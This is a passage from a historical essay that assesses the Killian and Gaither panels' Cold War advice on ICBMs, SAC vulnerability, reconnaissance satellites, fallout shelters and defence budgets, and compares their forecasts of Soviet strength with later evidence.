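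The agencies agreed in principle with a second group of proposals but would not act on them yet. The chief one concerned the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radar stations across the Arctic, which the panel wanted the government to install without waiting for technical refinements and to extend early to Greenland. The agencies rejected a handful of proposals outright. Besides the two that the panel's members had already given up, these included a re-examination of defence relations with Canada, an accelerated system for listening to ships in the Pacific, and detection equipment at harbour entrances.

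The Council handled the largest subjects separately. The Defense Department was to brief it on SAC's vulnerability and report by 1 December on the 1,500-mile missile, and the Council's Planning Board was to draft a decision on the ICBM. Eisenhower wanted the SAC briefing to cover where the bombers were exposed, how badly, and what could be done, without going into great detail about methods of protection.

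The Council's acceptance of the advice did not guarantee money, because Eisenhower would decide on any budget requests after the normal review. Agencies also had to carry out the advice within the existing national strategy. The Council did not monitor progress closely. Arthur Flemming, the director of the Office of Defense Mobilization, said that an outstanding group of scientists had made the study and the government "shouldn't just put it on the shelf". Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, complained that there were too many reports and not enough people working. Eisenhower sided mostly with Wilson, because he thought officials who had to write too many reports would gloss things over. Progress reports before the next annual review would be largely voluntary.

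The liveliest argument was about missiles. Harold Stassen wanted a separate project for the 1,500-mile missile. Eisenhower agreed in general, but said that if each side could fire a thousand missiles a day at the other, he would want to leave for Argentina. He wanted "a few of these missiles as a threat, but not 1000 or more", and said he would never wage war if this was the only way to do it.

This was compatible with the panel's advice, because a country could have an ICBM early, as the panel had urged, without building many. But missile programmes tend to grow beyond their original purpose. Wilson warned the same meeting of this, saying of new projects that "once they get started, we can't stop." By 1967 the United States had 1,000 ICBMs of a single type, the Minuteman.

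Eisenhower also asked for something the panel had not offered, a study by social scientists of how long civilisation could withstand such developments in weapons. A group of scholars and scientists delivered one in November 1956, and the Council discussed it the following February.

### The ICBM and the Teapot Committee

The scientific case for an American ICBM was a year older than the Killian Report. In October 1953 Gardner, then in charge of Air Force research, set up a committee of eleven scientists and engineers under the mathematician John von Neumann to review the service's long-range missiles. The committee, code-named the Teapot Committee, reported on 10 February 1954.

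The Air Force's Atlas missile was then making slow progress, partly because its warhead had to land within 1,500 feet of a target on another continent. The committee saw that the hydrogen bomb made such accuracy unnecessary. Weapon designers could now expect to put far more explosive power into a warhead light enough for a rocket, and a more powerful warhead can miss by more and still destroy the target. The committee proposed to allow an error of two to three nautical miles, eight to twelve times the old figure. The looser requirement made the guidance system easier to design, and a lighter warhead meant a smaller rocket. American tests that began in March 1954 confirmed that light, powerful warheads were possible.

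The committee doubted that the contractor, Convair, could do the job with its existing staff and methods, and called for a new organisation to manage it. It thought a crash programme could give the Air Force a working ICBM between 1960 and 1962. A RAND study had reached nearly the same conclusions two days earlier, but the committee had relied on RAND's data, so the agreement was only weak confirmation.

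The Air Force acted on much of this in 1954. It made Atlas its top priority and gave the programme a special office in California under General Bernard Schriever. By the time the Killian panel reported, the missile had a feasible design, a manager and Air Force support. The panel's recommendation, as the Air Force Historical Foundation quotes it, refers to "the present Air Force program". Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who led the Killian panel's work on communications, had served on the Teapot Committee.

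The panel's own contribution was to take the matter from the Air Force to the president. On 28 July 1955 Gardner, von Neumann and Schriever briefed the Council, and in September Eisenhower made the ICBM a national programme of the highest priority, seven months after the panel asked for it. Gardner might have got the decision without the panel, since he and his allies lobbied hard that summer and two senators had written to Eisenhower in support. But the panel's scientists didn't work for the Air Force, so their recommendation gave the president a better reason to believe Gardner.

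Atlas entered service in September 1959, a little before the earliest date the Teapot Committee had given. The Soviet Union flew an ICBM first, with a successful test in August 1957, more than a year before an Atlas flew its full range. But it deployed very few of the missiles and gained nothing like the "comparable position of advantage" that the panel had feared.

### From the 1,500-mile missile to Polaris

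The panel's push for a shorter-range missile went against an earlier decision. Wilson told the Council in August 1955 that his department had decided some years before not to press ahead with one, and General Twining said doubts about overseas bases had been an important reason. Robert Sprague, speaking for the panel, accepted a delay until December to choose among five competing plans.

The Defense Department reported on 30 November 1955, and in December Eisenhower approved two missile projects with the same priority as the ICBM. The Air Force would build Thor, and the Army and Navy would together build Jupiter, which the Navy hoped to fire from ships. Neither land-based missile did much to make the retaliatory force more secure. Thor reached Britain at about the same time that Atlas entered service at home, and Jupiter went to Italy and Turkey. Both missiles stood above ground at known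 sites, much closer to the Soviet Union than SAC's home bases, and crews had to load liquid fuel before firing them, so like parked bombers they were vulnerable to surprise attack.

The panel's suggestion that the government consider basing missiles on ships proved valuable. The Navy did not want to handle Jupiter's liquid oxygen at sea, and in 1956 weapon designers told it to expect a warhead light enough for a much smaller, solid-fuel missile. At the end of that year the Navy withdrew from Jupiter and turned to its own design, Polaris. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles. An enemy could not aim at a submarine it couldn't find, so Polaris provided both a missile and a secure retaliatory force.

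The panel allowed about ten years for developing a missile submarine, but the Navy had one in under six. The estimate was too cautious because the panel did not anticipate how quickly warheads would shrink and solid fuels would improve.

### Satellites and the right to fly over

The panel recommended a small satellite for its intelligence uses. In its comments of June 1955, the CIA gave a different reason to hurry. It thought that the Soviet Union was working hard towards a satellite, and that the first country to launch one would gain "incalculable prestige and recognition throughout the world". If the Soviet Union got there first, the CIA wrote, its propaganda would claim that communist science and industry were superior. Events followed this forecast closely when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The passages of the Killian Report that the State Department has printed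 contain no comparable warning.

In August 1955 the Council accepted a second recommendation, to re-examine the legal idea of freedom of space. Every country controls the air above its territory, so the U-2 flights broke international law, but nobody had settled whether that control extended to orbit. If a harmless scientific satellite crossed many countries and none objected, it would set a precedent for a later satellite with a camera. The Council had approved such a scientific satellite in May 1955. The CIA and the Defense Department wanted a civilian body to supervise it, so that nobody could doubt its peaceful purpose.

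That choice slowed the American satellite. Eisenhower's advisers kept it separate from the ballistic missile programmes, which had first claim on engineers and money, and its rocket was still in testing when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. But Sputnik helped resolve the legal question as the Council had hoped, because it passed over dozens of countries without permission. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Soviet Union had unintentionally done the United States a good turn.

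The Eisenhower Library's document guide, *Aerial Intelligence During Cold War*, lists a memorandum between Land and Killian, dated 10 February 1958, about discussing a reconnaissance satellite with the president. Eisenhower approved the Corona project that month. The panel had put off a large surveillance satellite because it would need an ICBM's rocket and a way to send back its information. Corona's designers avoided both problems by building a small satellite that dropped its exposed film back to Earth in a capsule, and launching it with the Thor missile.

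In August 1960 American crews recovered the first film capsule from a satellite, and its pictures covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The "continuous surveillance" that the panel described as the final aim did not come until the late 1970s, when satellites began to transmit pictures as they took them.

### Scoring the timetable

The panel first recommended that the government study what diplomatic advantage it could draw from Period II of the panel's timetable, the years of greatest American superiority. Condit (1998), the official historian of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reports in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956* that the Chiefs agreed to the study in April 1955 but cautioned against assuming that the Soviet Union could not mount a decisive attack in those years. They thought intelligence on Soviet bombs and bombers was too uncertain,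 and nobody knew what level of damage would be decisive. Their warning never reached the Council, which had already sent the matter to its Planning Board.

When the Board asked the agencies for ideas that autumn, none proposed any political or diplomatic action to exploit the lead. The CIA replied that it had "found it difficult to envisage methods" of supporting a more aggressive policy. The Board's February 1956 draft of national security policy contained no such proposals.

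As a forecast, the timetable did better on the American side than on the Soviet.

| Period | Panel's dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| I: American lead, exposed bombers | 1955 | SAC's bases were as exposed as the panel thought, but the Soviet Union had few aircraft able to attack them |
| II: greatest American lead | From 1956–57 to 1958–60 | The lead grew as forecast and lasted into the 1960s |
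| III: shrinking lead, possible defeat | From 1958–60 | In 1960 the Soviet Union had a handful of ICBMs, while SAC had about a third of its bombers on alert and the first Polaris submarine was at sea |
| IV: mutual destruction | By about 1965 | The Soviet Union had more than 200 ICBMs in 1965 and drew level in numbers around 1970 |

The panel's judgement of Period I was sound on the American side, where it could inspect airfields and count the planes on them, but it had to rely on estimates of Soviet bombers. In 1955 most Soviet long-range aircraft were copies of the wartime American B-29, which could reach the United States only on a one-way flight. A few of them might still have done terrible damage to undefended airfields, so the advice to protect SAC was reasonable. The Soviet Union was probably less tempted to strike first than the panel supposed.

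The panel's clearest error was its date for the end of Period II, and it made the error worse in August 1955, when Sprague told the Council that the members now leaned towards the end of 1958. The higher estimates behind that change reflected alarm over Soviet bombers that spring and summer. In July, by a widely repeated account, the Soviet air force had flown the same few Bisons past a Moscow air show more than once to make the fleet look larger. Eleven months after Sprague spoke, the U-2 photographed the empty Soviet bomber bases. The panel would have done better to keep its wide range and wait for the photographs its own members had arranged, although even 1960 proved too early.

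Period III is harder to judge because the panel made the danger conditional on Soviet forces growing faster than American protection against them. By 1960 the United States had done much to protect its bombers and missiles, partly on the panel's advice, so the warning may have helped prevent the danger. But the Soviet Union built few missiles and bombers in the 1950s for reasons other than American alert crews and submarines.

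How accurate the panel was about Period IV depends on how one reads the report. In Condit's summary, an attack by either side might already mean mutual destruction by mid-1958, which would make the forecast about seven years too early. Fuller accounts distinguish a dangerous transition that might begin in 1958 from mutual destruction about ten years away, and Condit seems to have combined the two. If the fuller accounts are correct, the panel was roughly right, though it is disputable whether Soviet forces could have survived an American first strike in 1965 and still destroyed the United States. The forecast concerned the direction of technology, so it did not depend on an accurate count of Soviet aircraft.

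Killian evidently still believed in the panel's method when he became the president's science adviser. He introduced a new analysis to Eisenhower as a follow-up to the 1955 report. Brockway McMillan, who had worked on the panel's defence study, presented charts of the American strategic position from 1956 to 1964. According to *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*, he said the results fit "the pattern of earlier conclusions" about the effect of technological change.

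### Poor bets and omissions

The panel's reputation comes from a few of its many recommendations, and most accounts leave out others that the Council accepted in August 1955. The panel supported the programme to power bombers with nuclear reactors, on which the government spent about a billion dollars before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. No reactor ever powered an aircraft. The panel also wanted faster work on high-energy aircraft fuels, which the Defense Department largely abandoned in 1959. It asked for a study of whether the country could use a force of nuclear-armed seaplanes, but the Navy gave up its jet seaplane bomber in 1959 as well.

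These mistakes were less serious than they might appear. In 1955 nobody knew which of several ways of protecting a retaliatory force would work, and a sensible adviser would have wanted to try more than one. But the panel backed both the reactor-powered bomber and the missile, and the published extracts give no sign that it expected the bomber to fail and the missile to succeed.

Defence against missiles went slowly too. The panel had asked for studies of it and for work on warning equipment. The warning work succeeded, and the first of the big missile-warning radars, in Greenland, entered service around the end of 1960. In his later notes for Eisenhower, Killian quoted his advisers' conclusion that the Army's missile-defence system, Nike-Zeus, could not help protect the retaliatory force before 1964 or 1965. The Army never deployed it.

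Several of the panel's successes were endorsements of existing policies or proposals. The Arctic radar line was government policy before the panel met, the Teapot Committee had backed Atlas, and scientists planning an international research year had called for a small satellite in October 1954. Killian later described the panel's work in similar terms.

The intelligence proposals also benefited from sponsors who stayed on as advisers. In 1955 the CIA turned Land's group into a permanent scientific advisory board, adding Killian and Wiesner, and Land chaired it for ten years. In January 1956 Eisenhower made Killian the first chairman of a new board of consultants that oversaw the intelligence agencies. When the U-2 ran into trouble with radar that August, Bissell could take the problem to the men who had proposed the aircraft.

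## What did the Gaither panel claim, and on what evidence?

In December 1956 Val Peterson, who ran the Federal Civil Defense Administration, proposed a national programme of shelters. The National Security Council (NSC) took up the proposal on 4 April 1957 and ordered four studies, according to *A Federal Shelter Program for Civil Defense* (Haskins, 1957). The NSC's record shows that officials on a special committee on shelters, at the Council of Economic Advisers and at the Treasury wrote three of them. The fourth went to the Science Advisory Committee, which set up the Security Resources Panel under Gaither.

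According to the State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*, the Council asked the panel for "the relative value of various active and passive measures to protect the civil population" in a nuclear attack. Active measures stop the attacker's bombers and missiles, while passive measures, such as shelters, protect people from the weapons that get through. The report Eisenhower received seven months later ranked a larger and safer nuclear striking force first and shelters second.

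### How a shelter study became a study of deterrence

Robert Sprague, who finished the job that Gaither began, explained why the panel's assignment was widened in War and Peace in the Nuclear Age's *Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986). Gaither, who also chaired RAND's board, agreed to direct the panel's study in mid-May 1957. By then RAND had completed its own 1956 study of how to protect SAC. When Albert Wohlstetter heard of the appointment, he briefed Gaither and the other trustees on RAND's results and urged a wider assignment for the panel. He argued that if SAC could survive a first strike, probably nobody would launch one, so protecting the bombers would save more people than any shelter programme. "All of us bought this suggestion," Sprague said.

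The Council's April wording already covered active and passive defence, although he remembered the change as adding them to the assignment. The change actually added deterrence. The panel wrote that it had also been asked to study the deterrent value of the retaliatory force, and the economic and political effects of a large shift in defence programmes, but it did not say who had asked.

RAND's study dealt first with bomber attack and then with ICBMs, against which it proposed warning and shelters for aircraft. The panel's recommendations for SAC are much the same and also address bomber attack first. The panel's technical adviser, Edward Oliver, and two of its project members came from RAND, so its agreement with RAND about the danger to SAC is not independent confirmation.

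The wider question was still reasonable, since a comparison of ways to keep civilians alive should include preventing the war. But the safety of SAC in 1959 depended heavily on how many missiles the Soviet Union would have built by then, while the value of a fallout shelter depends only loosely on the exact number of Soviet weapons.

### Ninety people and other people's studies

*Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), the Joint Committee on Defense Production's reprint of the report, lists more than ninety participants, including advisers and staff. That is about twice as many as the Killian panel's 42 scientists and engineers. Jerome Wiesner of MIT and Hector Skifter, who ran an electronics laboratory, led the working group on active defence. William Webster, an electricity executive, and James Perkins of the Carnegie Corporation, a charitable foundation, led the group on passive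 defence. Robert Prim, a Bell Telephone Laboratories mathematician, directed the quantitative assessments, and a fourth group studied social, economic and political questions. Rabi, Fisk and Killian formed a subcommittee of the Science Advisory Committee for the project.

Sprague, Wiesner, Baxter, Doolittle and Brockway McMillan had all served on the Killian study. The nearly 70 project members included Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 project for the CIA, and employees of Boeing, Lockheed, Hughes and Raytheon, companies that could expect to sell some of what the report recommended. None of the aircraft companies had a seat on the steering committee, which took full responsibility for the text.

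Gaither fell ill and stepped down as director in September. Sprague succeeded him that month, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. William Foster, a chemical company executive, was co-director. Gaither returned as a member of the advisory panel, whose senior figures included former secretary of defense Robert Lovett, and gave Eisenhower a preliminary account of the report on 4 November.

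Paul Nitze, who had drafted the alarming policy paper of 1950, was only a project member. But Burr and Wampler (2004), in *The Master of the Game*, write that he played a key role in drafting the report, and Sprague remembered him attending many of the steering committee's morning meetings. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography, Nitze had attacked Eisenhower's defence policy in a private memorandum of 1954, warned that 1958 and 1960 would be especially dangerous years, and thought an arbitrary ceiling on defence spending foolhardy. The 1957 report also warned of near-term danger and asked for money well above the ceiling. This does not prove that those views came from Nitze, since the intelligence estimates pointed the same way. He was also an important source for Morton Halperin's early scholarly article on the panel, which may have helped to establish his place in later accounts.

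According to the letter that opens the Security Resources Panel's *Report to the President* (1957), the steering committee decided early that the panel "would not try for invention" and would concentrate on the many studies that large and experienced groups had already made. Panel members read these studies and spent considerable time with the people who had written them to learn their assumptions and how they had conducted their war games. Land's group in 1954 had also worked from other people's ideas, but it had turned a rejected design into a complete reconnaissance system, and the Gaither panel produced nothing of that kind.

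The panel was able to cover air defence, shelters, missiles, the federal budget and the organisation of the Pentagon in about six months because it reviewed existing work. But if ten studies all start from the same intelligence estimate of Soviet missiles, their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is right. The panel's staff wrote 500 pages of background studies, but Killian told the Council's staff that the panel had not officially adopted them. According to the Council's briefing note, the report it did adopt was 28 pages long with its annexes, compared with 190 for the Killian Report.

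### What Sprague learned in Omaha

The panel's best evidence was about SAC. According to Sprague, the whole steering committee visited SAC headquarters in Omaha but learned very little from General LeMay, who had commanded SAC until that summer and treated the visitors like the Chamber of Commerce. Sprague complained to Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, and went back in mid-September with Foster, Wiesner and Webster.

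This time they saw a large map of SAC's 30 or so bases in the United States, marked with the number and type of bombers at each base and the time they had taken to get into the air in a recent exercise. Sprague compared those times with the tactical warning SAC could expect, which was the time between radar detecting Soviet bombers and their arrival. He concluded that not one American plane would leave the ground in time.

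Documents from the time are a little less stark. When Sprague briefed Eisenhower privately on 7 November, the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records him as saying that a "relatively small number" of planes could have taken off on an attack in time, and that SAC had since improved. The number depended partly on which planes were counted. By Sprague's account, Air Force Secretary James Douglas had told him the day before that at least 168 bombers would survive a surprise attack. Sprague answered that those planes would be fleeing to civilian airfields with skeleton crews, no weapons and too little fuel to reach the Soviet Union. LeMay, who was present, confirmed this.

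LeMay had not been worried in Omaha, and the report does not give his reason. Sprague recalled that LeMay took him alone into a room full of receiving equipment and told him that SAC aircraft flying around and over the Soviet Union would detect any massing of Soviet bombers, and that he would then destroy the bombers before they took off. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied, "No, it's not national policy, but it's my policy." Wiesner remembered LeMay saying something milder, that his job was to make it possible for the president to change his mind. Sprague thought Wiesner might be recalling a different conversation.

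If LeMay's intelligence was as good as he believed, SAC was much safer than its exercise times suggested. The panel prudently did not count on advance notice of an attack, which it called strategic warning, and wrote that the country had "no assurance" of receiving it. But a reader of the report could not have known that a senior Air Force officer disagreed or what he proposed to do instead.

The present danger also depended on whether Soviet crews would be willing to fly one-way missions. Sprague had in mind bombers that lacked the range to return home and would land in Canada or Mexico after attacking. John McCloy, a banker on the advisory panel, told the Council that he had not been to SAC's headquarters and had to take other people's word for its vulnerability.

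### The Soviet Union in numbers

The panel could not inspect anything on the Soviet side, so it used the intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet capabilities. It dealt with intentions in one sentence, writing that it had found no evidence since 1945 "to refute the conclusion that USSR intentions are expansionist". The panel thus started with the conclusion and looked for evidence against it. The report does not discuss how likely the Soviet leaders were to attack, though a government can want to expand its influence and still be unwilling to risk a nuclear war.

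In its first set of figures, the Security Resources Panel put Soviet national output at more than a third of American output and growing one and a half times as fast. According to a chart for 1956, the Soviet Union made twice as many machine tools as the United States and half as much steel, but only one car for every 58 American ones.

The panel added that even if Soviet growth fell to half its present rate by 1980, Soviet output would be more than half of American output that year. Its own figures do not easily support this. Elsewhere it assumes that American output will grow by 3½ per cent a year, which implies Soviet growth of about 5¼ per cent. If that rate fell steadily to half by 1980, Soviet output would reach only about two fifths of American output. It would approach half if growth did not slow at all.

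Military spending was more important to the argument. The panel estimated that the Soviet Union would spend the equivalent of $40 billion on its armed forces in 1957 and $17 billion on investment in heavy industry, a total that roughly matched American spending on the same two things. If Soviet military spending kept rising as it had in the 1950s while American spending stayed level, it might be double the American figure within ten years. Sprague said in an interview for War and Peace in the Nuclear Age that this comparison had interested the panel more than the exact number of missiles. The comparison rested on estimates, since nobody in Washington could read the real Soviet military accounts.

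The panel then listed what it thought the money had bought since 1946:

| Forces | The panel's figure |
|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Enough for at least 1,500 weapons |
| Long-range bombers | 1,500 copies of the B-29, since largely replaced by jets |
| Short-range jet bombers | 3,000 |
| Ballistic missiles | 700-nautical-mile type in production for at least a year; 950-mile type tested |
| ICBMs | Development "probably surpassed us" |
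| Submarines | 250 to 300 new long-range boats, and 200 partly modernised |
| Fighters | 10,000 |
| Anti-aircraft missiles | At least 60 sites with over 3,600 launching pads |
| Ground radars | 4,000 |
| Army | 175 divisions |

According to a footnote to this passage, nobody could know any of the numbers precisely because of the nature of intelligence sources, but the approximate size of each, and even more so the overall scale of the achievement, were "well established by the available data". This is a strong claim, because it expresses equal confidence in figures that rested on different kinds of evidence. An army division or a fighter regiment is easier to observe than a weapons laboratory's plans for the next three years.

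The panel recorded one piece of evidence that pointed to a smaller threat. The Soviet Union had built few long-range jet bombers in recent months and seemed to lack the means to refuel its many medium bombers in flight. The panel inferred that Soviet leaders were "probably taking a calculated risk" by shifting much of their effort from bombers to long-range missiles. That was a reasonable guess a month after Sputnik, but the Soviet Union would also have built few bombers if it was in no hurry to build any large force able to reach the United States. The report does not mention that explanation, and its most alarming forecast depends on the inferred shift to missiles.

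### Periods A to D

Like the Killian panel, the Gaither panel divided the future into four periods. Its timetable, written "Under Our Present Programs and Assumed Russian Programs", describes what would happen if the United States did nothing new and Soviet programs went as estimated. The panel called an attack decisive if it essentially eliminated the victim's ability to strike back, reduced the victim's civil, political or cultural life to chaos, or did both.

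| Period | Expected dates | Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Late 1957 to 1959 or early 1960 | Each side's bombers are exposed when they are not on alert | A surprise attack by either side might almost disarm the other |
| B | Until 1961 or 1962 | The Soviet Union probably has a significant ICBM force; the United States probably has neither a comparable force nor any warning of missiles | SAC could be completely vulnerable |
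| C | Until 1970–75 | Both sides have many ICBMs and early warning | An attack could be decisive against a country without fallout shelters |
| D | From 1970–75 | Both sides have accurate, quick-firing missiles and improving defences | An attack might kill nearly everyone in the cities |

The panel judged that in Period A Soviet bombers were as exposed as SAC's, and that SAC could already deliver a decisive attack if it struck first. Once SAC had an effective alert, it could do so even after a surprise attack. The panel thought this might be the best time to negotiate from strength, because the American position might never be so strong again.

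People remember the report for its warning about Period B. In the panel's scenario, Soviet missiles would first strike SAC's bases and weapon stores, and Soviet bombers would then attack a country that could no longer retaliate. The missiles could succeed because the planned radars could not detect them and none of SAC's bases would be hardened by then. The report concludes on its final page that by 1959 the Soviet Union "may be able to launch an attack with ICBMs carrying megaton warheads", to which SAC would be almost completely vulnerable under the programmes of the time. The panel called the next two years critical and the risk of inaction "unacceptable".

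The panel could check the American half of the sentence against Pentagon schedules, which showed when the radars would be ready and how many bombers would be on alert. The Soviet half depended on whether the missiles would work, be accurate enough and be numerous enough, and the report does not say how many there would be. A note that Cutler's staff prepared for the Council in January 1958 gives a possible 100 Soviet ICBMs by late 1959, or about three for each of the 31 bases SAC then had. With ten missiles, most of the bases would have escaped, and the forecast would have been wrong even if all the panel's findings about SAC were correct.

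The Gaither panel's dates are close to those of the Killian panel's dangerous Period III. But the Killian panel had said the danger depended on which country moved faster, while the Gaither panel named a specific year and weapon.

Periods C and D drew less attention. The panel assumed that by Period C the United States would have hardened its missile bases and built its radars, and would have many bombers able to take off within 7 to 22 minutes. Safety would then depend partly on shelters, because a country without them could suffer a decisive blow even if its weapons survived. The panel's forecast for Period D was bleaker than the Killian panel's forecast of mutual destruction. It expected "a period of extremely unstable equilibrium" with no end to "moves and counter-moves", in which a temporary advance, such as a reliable defence against missiles, could let one side nearly annihilate the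 other.

### Missiles, alert and dispersal

The panel ranked its proposals by value relative to cost and gave the highest value to protecting and enlarging the retaliatory force. It first addressed Soviet bombers, because that threat already existed. It recommended that an adequate number of SAC planes, possibly 500, be able to take off with their weapons aboard within the warning time. It also proposed extending the radar lines at sea so that Soviet aircraft could not fly around the ends, and defending the bases with anti-aircraft missiles.

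The panel proposed countering the ICBM with a warning radar, a faster alert, and the dispersal of SAC's aircraft to other military airfields and perhaps to commercial ones, which would give Soviet planners more targets to hit at the same moment. It also wanted shelters for a large part of the aircraft, able to withstand blast pressures of 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. Sprague said that two or three pounds per square inch could destroy a missile standing in the open.

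The panel then asked for far more missiles, for the stated purpose of matching the force that the Soviet Union was expected to have early:

| | Planned | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs (Atlas and Titan) | 80 | 600, by mid-1963 |
| IRBMs (Thor and Jupiter) | 60 | 240, by the end of 1960 |
| Polaris submarines | 6 by 1965 | About 18 |
| First Polaris submarine in service | 1963 | At least a year earlier |

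More missiles would not by themselves make the force safe, since an enemy could destroy 600 on open launch pads more easily than 80 in concrete. The panel therefore wanted all the ICBM bases hardened except those of the first Atlas group, and it valued Polaris for its mobility and security from attack. But it also wanted the Thor and Jupiter missiles, the most exposed of all, sent overseas quickly, with the first squadron in place by late 1958. It preferred an early missile force, even a vulnerable one. It argued that several kinds of weapon in several places would complicate an enemy's defence and add to his uncertainty.

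The same category included stronger American and allied forces for small wars, which the panel thought might be more likely than a general war in the next few years. The panel also suggested a study of when nuclear weapons could contribute to small wars, conducted at the national level rather than by any one military service.

### What shelters could do

The panel put shelters in its second category, measures of "somewhat lower than highest value". It examined a medium-sized attack in which 2,500 megatons reached American targets, divided between military bases and cities. It estimated that without protection, about half the population would be casualties, and that fallout shelters for everyone would save nearly half of those people. If the attack fell only on military targets, the shelters would do as well or better, saving perhaps 50 million lives. They would cost about $25 billion, or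 about $125 for each of the 200 million people the panel was planning for in 1966, much of it for equipment and two or three weeks' supplies.

The panel knew of no other addition to American defence that offered as much protection under such varied conditions as fallout shelters. Fallout takes time to come down, so people who survive the blast have between one and five hours to reach a fallout shelter, even without early warning. A blast shelter protects only the people already inside it. Blast shelters might cut casualties to about 10 per cent of the population for a further $20 to $30 billion, but the panel put them off for a year of research. It expected money spent on air defence to save as many lives and to protect buildings as well.

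The panel found that current and planned air defences would give little protection against bombers that flew low or jammed the radars. It still preferred air defence to blast shelters, but admitted that this preference assumed engineers "can and will" eliminate both faults. It wanted a highly effective system by 1963 but thought this unlikely unless the Pentagon gave a competent technical group clear responsibility for planning it. It also wanted cities defended against ICBMs at the earliest possible date, although nobody had yet built or tested such a defence.

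The panel also argued that shelters would strengthen deterrence. As long as American cities were unprotected, the Soviet Union and America's allies might doubt that the United States would use SAC in response to anything except a direct attack on itself. Sheltering the population would make the threat more believable. The foreword to the 1976 reprint raises the objection, familiar by then, that an adversary who sees a country protecting its people may conclude that it is preparing to fight. Neither argument rests on evidence about what Soviet leaders thought of American shelters.

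The panel judged that sheltered survivors "could pull through and remake a way of life" if there were stockpiles for six to twelve months, a strong central organisation and careful planning in advance. But it conceded that far too little was known about how an industrial economy recovers, and even less about what the survivors would need.

### Forty-four billion dollars

The panel estimated what its programme would cost in each fiscal year and compared the result with the federal budget. These are the figures in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's reprint, in billions of dollars:

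| | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected surplus without the programme | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 33.3 |
| Highest-value measures | 2.87 | 4.56 | 5.04 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 19.09 |
| Lower-value measures | 1.86 | 4.38 | 6.88 | 6.01 | 6.00 | 25.13 |
| Whole programme | 4.73 | 8.94 | 11.92 | 9.66 | 8.97 | 44.22 |
| Surplus or deficit with the programme | −1.73 | −4.24 | −5.32 | −1.16 | +1.53 | −10.92 |

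The first row is based on a defence budget of $38 billion every year, to which the programme's cost would be added. In 1961, the peak year, defence would cost about $50 billion, nearly a third more than planned. Defence spending would rise from 8½ per cent of national output, the panel's figure for 1957, to about 10 per cent. The panel pointed out that the country had spent 14 per cent during the Korean War and 41 per cent at the height of the Second World War.

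Existing taxes would just cover the highest-value measures, with $130 million to spare in 1959 and about the same in 1960. Paying for both categories would mean a deficit for four years, and the panel expected it to require higher taxes, a somewhat larger debt, substantial savings elsewhere and slower road building. A president who accepted the warning about SAC could therefore pay for the remedy without accepting the shelters, and the ranking made that easy.

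The surplus depended on national output growing by 3½ per cent a year without interruption or inflation. A recession had already begun in the summer of 1957. The panel mentioned that a recession was possible and argued that extra defence spending would help to sustain employment.

Killian later explained that the panel had meant the figures, despite their two decimal places, to show orders of magnitude. According to the January briefing note, the total left out $17 billion of further measures that the country might need later. The shelters alone would cost about $25 billion over perhaps five years, which is hard to reconcile with the $25.13 billion for the whole second category, since that also covered air defence and a start on missile defence. This may be because the panel expected private investment to pay for some of the shelter programme and some spending to continue after 1963.

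The panel also doubted that the Defense Department could use the money well. New weapons no longer fitted the traditional division between the services, and the panel wrote that the government had lost the ability to concentrate resources and control spending. It proposed a staff that would answer only to the secretary of defense, who would choose and release its officers himself. It advised against a radical reorganisation, which might weaken the country's defence while under way.

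### Too few solid facts

Halfway through the report, after the tables of Soviet forces, the panel wrote that the country had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, and not enough to show how they were changing. This seems to conflict with its earlier footnote, which called the overall picture well established. Both statements could be true of the past, since analysts may know roughly what a country has built without knowing the details. But the forecast for 1959 depended on how Soviet forces were changing, which the panel said it did not have enough facts to show.

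Like the Killian panel in 1955, the Gaither panel called for new techniques and for the use of every available means of getting hard intelligence and strategic warning, "even if some risks have to be taken". Eisenhower was still limiting U-2 flights. The report names no aircraft, but the panel was very probably asking him to allow more of these flights, since Bissell was on its roster and some members were cleared for especially sensitive intelligence. The panel wanted the money committed at once, so better intelligence could correct the programme only after it had begun.

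The timetable ends with one sentence, under the heading "Implications of the Table", on the great importance of "a continuing attempt to arrive at a dependable agreement on the limitation of armaments". The foreword to the congressional reprint says the panel "entirely neglected" arms control. This is a little unfair, because the panel also hoped that a stronger alliance would improve the prospects for an agreement. But it gave arms limitation no working group, no place in its ranking and no money, although it had just described a future in which neither side could safely stop arming.

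## How wrong was the Gaither Report, and why?

The Gaither panel's worst mistake was expecting the Soviet Union to have a significant force of ICBMs by 1959. The first Soviet ICBM unit was not ready until about the end of that year, and in the summer of 1961 the Soviet Union still had only four launchers. The panel's other claims about Soviet strength ranged from roughly right to nearly double the true figure.

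| | The panel in 1957 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | Soviet development "probably surpassed us"; a significant force by 1959 | The Soviet Union flew one first, but had 4 launchers in mid-1960, 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963 |
| Long-range bombers | 1,500 copies of the B-29, since largely replaced by jets | About 850 copies; roughly 150 modern long-range bombers by 1960 |
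| Nuclear material | Enough for at least 1,500 weapons | Perhaps 650 finished weapons in 1957 and 1,600 in 1960 |
| National output | More than a third of American output; more than half by 1980 even if growth halved | About two fifths in the late 1950s; estimates for 1980 run from two fifths to more than half |
| Military spending | About equal to American spending; perhaps double within ten years | Probably not above American spending until about 1971, and never double |

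Some of these comparisons are inexact. The panel counted the weapons that could be made from Soviet nuclear material, while later unofficial estimates count finished weapons, so the figure of 1,500 may have been more accurate than it looks. Most of the jets that replaced the B-29 copies could not reach the United States and return, and the Soviet Union never built a large fleet that could. In a paper reposted by The Black Vault, CIA analysts counted only 195 heavy bombers and tankers as late as October 1972.

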